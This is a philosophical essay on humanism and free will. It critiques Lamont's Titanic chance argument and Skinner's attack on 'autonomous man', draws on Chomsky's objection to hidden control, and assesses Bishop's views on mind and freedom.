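Lamont admits in *The Philosophy of Humanism* that most naturalist and materialist philosophers have favoured a determinist account of freedom. He argues against it partly by appealing to chance. When the Titanic hit an iceberg in 1912, two separate chains of causes met, and no common cause had brought the ship and the ice together. Lamont says the collision would still have been a matter of chance even if experts could have shown it was certain from the moment the ship left England.

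This kind of chance doesn't help Lamont, because a determinist can accept it. Two events can coincide without a common cause even if the past fixed both of them. Lamont needs to show that a person with exactly the same past could choose either way, and the Titanic example doesn't support that. He also appeals to people's strong feeling of freedom when they decide, but concedes in the book that the feeling "does not in itself amount to knowledge".

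Lamont could give up his belief in libertarian free will without losing his ethics. In *The Affirmative Ethics of Humanism*, he stresses the joy of life and working for the good of the community, and recommends using reason and scientific method to solve ethical problems, all of which a determinist can endorse.

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) attacks the idea of *autonomous man*, an inner person who originates behaviour and is therefore to blame for it. He argues that people who value this inner person still control others, but by weak or hidden methods. A teacher who claims, as Socrates did, only to help students give birth to their own ideas gives them the credit for their successes and escapes blame for their failures. If a child is using a knife dangerously, his parents can take it away, shame him or explain what might happen. Skinner says that the explanation works only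 because the child was earlier trained to respond to words, and that people overlook this training and credit autonomous man.

He is right that explanations have effects and depend on a person's history. But a child who understands *why* he shouldn't cut towards himself can apply the lesson to a chisel, and can object if his parents give him a foolish rule. Autonomy in this sense requires the ability to assess reasons, and a humanist can value it without believing in an uncaused inner self.

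In his 1971 critique of Skinner's book, on chomsky.info, the linguist Noam Chomsky asks what objection anyone could have to narrow and effective controls if freedom and dignity are only relics of mystical beliefs. Skinner's own discussion of propaganda suggests an answer. He observes that we condemn people for secretly changing other people's minds, because a person who can't see what is happening "cannot escape or counterattack". That is a good reason to object to hidden control even if every choice has causes.

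Skinner did not think he was abolishing human beings. In the book's closing words, reproduced in idiolect's *Quote #251* (2010), he says that only "the autonomous inner man" disappears, and that we largely make the environment that controls us. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who design a school or a prison usually don't have to live in it. He also considered himself a humanist of a kind. In a line from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he defines a humanist as someone whose environment has made him "concerned for the future of mankind".

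Bishop thinks physicalists, who hold that only matter and energy really exist, have overreacted to the loss of God. "Humanism is not physicalism," he writes. He thinks reasons sometimes cause us to move, and that mind then moves matter without breaking any physical law, but he doesn't explain in detail how this happens. If reasons are distinct from anything physical, he has to answer Jaegwon Kim's question of what they add to the physical causes. If they are brain processes, mind can move matter without difficulty, but then he doesn't disagree with physicalism on this point.

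Bishop's account of freedom is more useful. Someone who turns down a party invitation by saying "I'm not free" may be ill, or may simply prefer another party, and friends can disagree about how good the excuse is. Bishop thinks real questions about freedom are like this, and that libertarians and determinists both go wrong by asking whether everyone has absolute freedom or nobody has any. A compatibilist could accept most of this account.

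Bishop goes further and says that people can't all lack free will all the time, or they would not be people. A sceptic can answer that people would still love, reason and suffer without the control that basic desert requires. Bishop also allows that some people, such as those in a coma, may lack free will all the time. He still calls them people, so he can't consistently make free will a condition of being a person.
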